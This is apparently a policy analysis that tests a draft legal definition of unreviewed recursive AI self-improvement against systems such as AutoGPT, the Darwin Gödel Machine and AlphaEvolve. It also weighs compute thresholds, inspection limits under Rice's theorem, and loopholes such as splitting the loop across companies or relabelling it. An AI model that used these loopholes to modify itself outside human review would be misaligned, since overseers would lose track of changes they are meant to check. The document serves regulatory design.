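| Program | (a) AI changes an AI system | (b) Result makes further changes | (c) No review between rounds | (d) Scale or gain | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File editor | No | No | No | No | No |
| Compiler that builds its successor | No | No | No | No | No |
| Hyperparameter search with TPE | Doubtful | No | Yes | No | No |
| AutoML (the 2016 architecture search) | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
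| AutoGPT, ordinary use | No | No | Depends on a setting | No | No |
| AutoGPT, continuous mode, editing its own source | Yes | Yes, after a restart | Yes | No | No |
| BabyAGI, original | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| BabyAGI, newer version | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | No | No |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| AlphaEvolve, used on Gemini's training | Yes | Possibly | Probably not | Doubtful | Probably not |
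| Large laboratory whose models each train the next, unreviewed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row is a hypothetical example that the definition covers. It is included because the definition excludes every other example in the table, and a definition that covered nothing would also exclude them.

The architecture search gets a "No" under (b) only because of the rule about training runs. The search kept adjusting its controller, which then designed more networks, so on a loose reading an AI system had changed itself and kept running. Reinforcement learning for large language models works the same way, and at a big developer it could easily exceed 10^24 operations. Without the rule, the definition would cover a standard method of training chatbots.

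A weakness of the rule is that a developer could describe months of automated research as one long training run. That description would be hard to defend if agents had rewritten the training code along the way, since people would not have settled the code beforehand. But a developer could probably run a good deal of model-written training data through a fixed procedure and stay outside the definition.

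The answer under (b) for the newer BabyAGI, whose code-writing functions stay the same, depends on whether "the changed system" means the whole program or only the part that writes code. The whole program is the more natural reading, and it would make the answer yes.

AlphaEvolve could meet element (b) if Google runs it on a later Gemini model that trained with AlphaEvolve's tiling rule, because an improved system would then be making further changes. But people would normally test that model before using it, so AlphaEvolve would not meet element (c). Vuskovic and Nawalgaria report that JetBrains, a software company that uses AlphaEvolve, told Google Cloud that "Engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision". Review is also fairly easy where the output is short. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* describes the program AlphaEvolve found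 for scheduling data center jobs as simple code that engineers can read and debug.

The other way the definition might cover AlphaEvolve is through its prompts, which it can also evolve and which nobody reviews between rounds. Prompts count as agent code, so this satisfies (a), (b) and (c) if the prompts steer a search for changes to an AI system. The definition would still exclude it, but only because of its scale. Even 10,000 candidate programs, each needing 100 hours on a processor that does 10^12 operations a second, would take just 3.6 × 10^21 operations.

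The Darwin Gödel Machine also meets the first three elements and fails only the fourth. If the $22,000 spent on its run bought tokens at $3 per million, and the models used 100 billion weights per token (an assumption, since the companies don't publish the figure), the run took about 1.5 × 10^21 operations, less than a six-hundredth of the limit. The system also fails the test of gain, because closed commercial agents still beat it on programming benchmarks, assuming those are a fair stand-in for AI research.

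### The same test without scale

Deleting element (d) brings in much of the academic work on self-improving agents.

| Experiment | Covered without (d)? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes | Each agent can edit the next |
| Its comparison run with a fixed editor | No | The edited agents never edit anything |
| Gödel Agent and Hyperagents | Yes | They can also rewrite the procedure for making changes |
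| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Yes | It chooses agents by the success of their descendants |
| SEAL | Probably | The model chooses its own training data and settings |
| Live-SWE-Agent | Doubtful | It makes its tools and uses them within a single job |
| Newer BabyAGI | Probably | It builds new functions from old ones |
| Karpathy's autoresearch | No | The small model it trains never edits the script |

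Zhang and colleagues describe other experiments, some of which the definition would cover. It would not cover Automated Design of Agentic Systems, because the agent that designs the other agents is fixed. It would cover a 2025 system by Robeyns and others, in which one agent solves programming problems and edits its own code.

None of these projects is large, and a ban without element (d), the scale element, would criminalize publishable research. A duty to report would only require the researchers to file a form. A legislature could therefore omit the scale element from a short registration requirement and include it in anything more burdensome. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, take a similar view of reporting and auditing. They think the stronger requirements make most sense for companies whose systems are at the frontier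 of AI research ability or exceed a meaningful threshold of it, and they warn that setting the threshold will involve difficult trade-offs.

### Rice's theorem

An inspector cannot have a perfect tool for determining from a program's code whether the program would ever improve itself. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Under the theorem, no general procedure can correctly decide from code, for every program, whether the program's behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

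The reason is easiest to see by supposing that the tool exists. Take any program P that only performs calculations, and write a second program that runs P and then, if P ever finishes, improves itself. The tool's verdict on the second program would reveal whether P finishes. But Alan Turing had already proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the tool cannot exist. (Strictly, Rice's theorem concerns the results a program computes, but this argument works for self-improvement as well.)

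The theorem has limited consequences for a legislator. It applies to a single method that must work on every possible program, and does not rule out judging a particular one. An engineer can read the script that tries 64 combinations of settings and be sure that it never edits itself. A checking tool can also be useful even if it sometimes returns "unsure", and a developer can stop a program from changing its own files by locking them.

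A regulator can also examine what a program has done. For example, an inspector can read the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive of edits without predicting anything. Elements (a), (b) and (c) all concern past events like these edits. A definition that covers any program "capable of" improving itself requires a prediction. The theorem matters less here than a practical obstacle, which is that an inspector cannot tell from AutoGPT's code what AutoGPT will do next, because that depends on a language model on another company's computers.

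A law that relies on records of past changes would miss a program that has never changed itself but may do so later. Such a law needs to require logs, and probably also notice to the regulator before a changed system begins its first round of further changes.

### Loops split between organizations

Suppose one company sells a model, and a second company's agents use it to write a training procedure. A third company trains a new model with that procedure and licenses it to the first, whose agents start the next round. The loop meets all four elements, but no single company runs it. If each company uses 4 × 10^23 operations in a year, each is below the limit, even though their combined total of 1.2 × 10^24 exceeds it.

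*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that any account of autonomous improvement must specify how much humans are involved and where. If companies split the improvement loop between them, each could say that another did the human review. A statute could treat companies as running one process if they are under common ownership or have agreed to exchange improvements. It could then require at least one of them to keep the full record of who reviewed what.

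The definition would still miss improvements that pass between developers through publication. A university might release better agent code, and a company might use it to build a model that the university later adopts, without any agreement between them. Counting such cases would treat most of open-source AI as a single loop, so a drafter should probably accept the gap. A rule that applied only to people who know their work feeds a covered loop would close part of it.

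### Gains that appear later

The measured gain from self-modification depends on when the software is tested and which model it runs on. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 10 points more than the starting agent when both ran on OpenAI's o3-mini (33.0 against 23.0 percent), but 40.5 points more when both ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A regulator who tested only with the weaker model would have missed about three-quarters of the gain the same code could produce.

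Changes to a training procedure can take longer to show. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that their full effect appears only after the next training run, which can last three months or more. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* includes this delay in its model, where a gain feeds back into the loop only after a successor has been trained and checked.

This is one reason for element (d) to offer scale as an alternative to gain. A developer knows how much computing it has used without waiting for a result. For smaller loops, the statute could require a new test whenever the developer connects the agent code to a stronger model. It should also start the developer's duties on the date of the test. Otherwise, a researcher could retroactively break the law because another company released a better model.

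### Thresholds that age

As methods improve, developers need less compute to build equally capable systems, so a fixed compute limit covers fewer of them. Automated research could make this happen very quickly. Chan, Winter and colleagues use estimates from three fields of AI research to calculate that the pace of progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, if no other bottleneck emerged.

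Suppose that better methods now halve the computing needed for a given result each year. If progress became ten times faster, they would halve it ten times in a year, and a developer could do with 10^21 operations what had taken 10^24. A limit that an agency reviewed annually would be too high by a factor of about a thousand by the next review. The estimates are uncertain, and a shortage of computing for experiments might prevent any such acceleration, but the law would matter most if progress did accelerate this much.

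The limit can also become too low. If chips get cheaper, the university with 64 of them will pass 10^24 while doing ordinary work.

The test of gain stays current longer because it compares each result with the systems on sale at the time. However, companies may keep their best models to themselves. Half of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear view expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal. If a company already had an unreleased model better than anything on sale, any change it made would meet the test of gain. The test would then cover some trivial edits, but only at companies that a regulator would want to watch anyway.

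### A fixed text, an agency or a list of exclusions

A fixed definition is the most predictable choice, and elected legislators are accountable for it. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Others wanted rules that adapt, and one expected any threshold set early to look "pretty silly" in hindsight.

An agency could adjust the definition faster, but it might abuse that power. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow research at every company except a favored one. An agency that could rewrite element (b) could easily do this by redefining "round" so that the favored company's process never had a second round.

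Congress could fix elements (a), (b) and (c), which describe what happened and should age slowly, and let an agency change only the number and the official test in (d). It could limit each change to a factor of ten and require the agency to apply it to every developer and give notice before it takes effect. To prepare for a sudden acceleration in AI progress, Congress could also write a second, lower limit into the statute, to apply once outside auditors found that progress had reached a stated pace. This follows the advice of Chan, Winter and colleagues to prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence emerges. However, the auditors would again face the difficulty of measuring the pace of progress.

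*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* recommends examples and explicit exclusions because they prevent disputes over borderline cases. The exclusions for this definition might name compilers, automatic updaters, file editors and searches for training settings. An engineer whose program is on the list could then see that it is excluded without working through the four elements.

A list is a poor substitute for the elements, though, because it leaves out new programs, as the intrusion software exclusions do. A laboratory could also claim an exclusion by calling its loop a "hyperparameter search", even if the model each search produced ran the next one. Each exclusion should therefore have a condition, as the 2017 exclusion for software updates did. The exclusion should not apply if the resulting system goes on to select or make further changes to an AI system. The engineer's overnight search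 would then stay exempt however large it grew, but the laboratory's loop would not be exempt.
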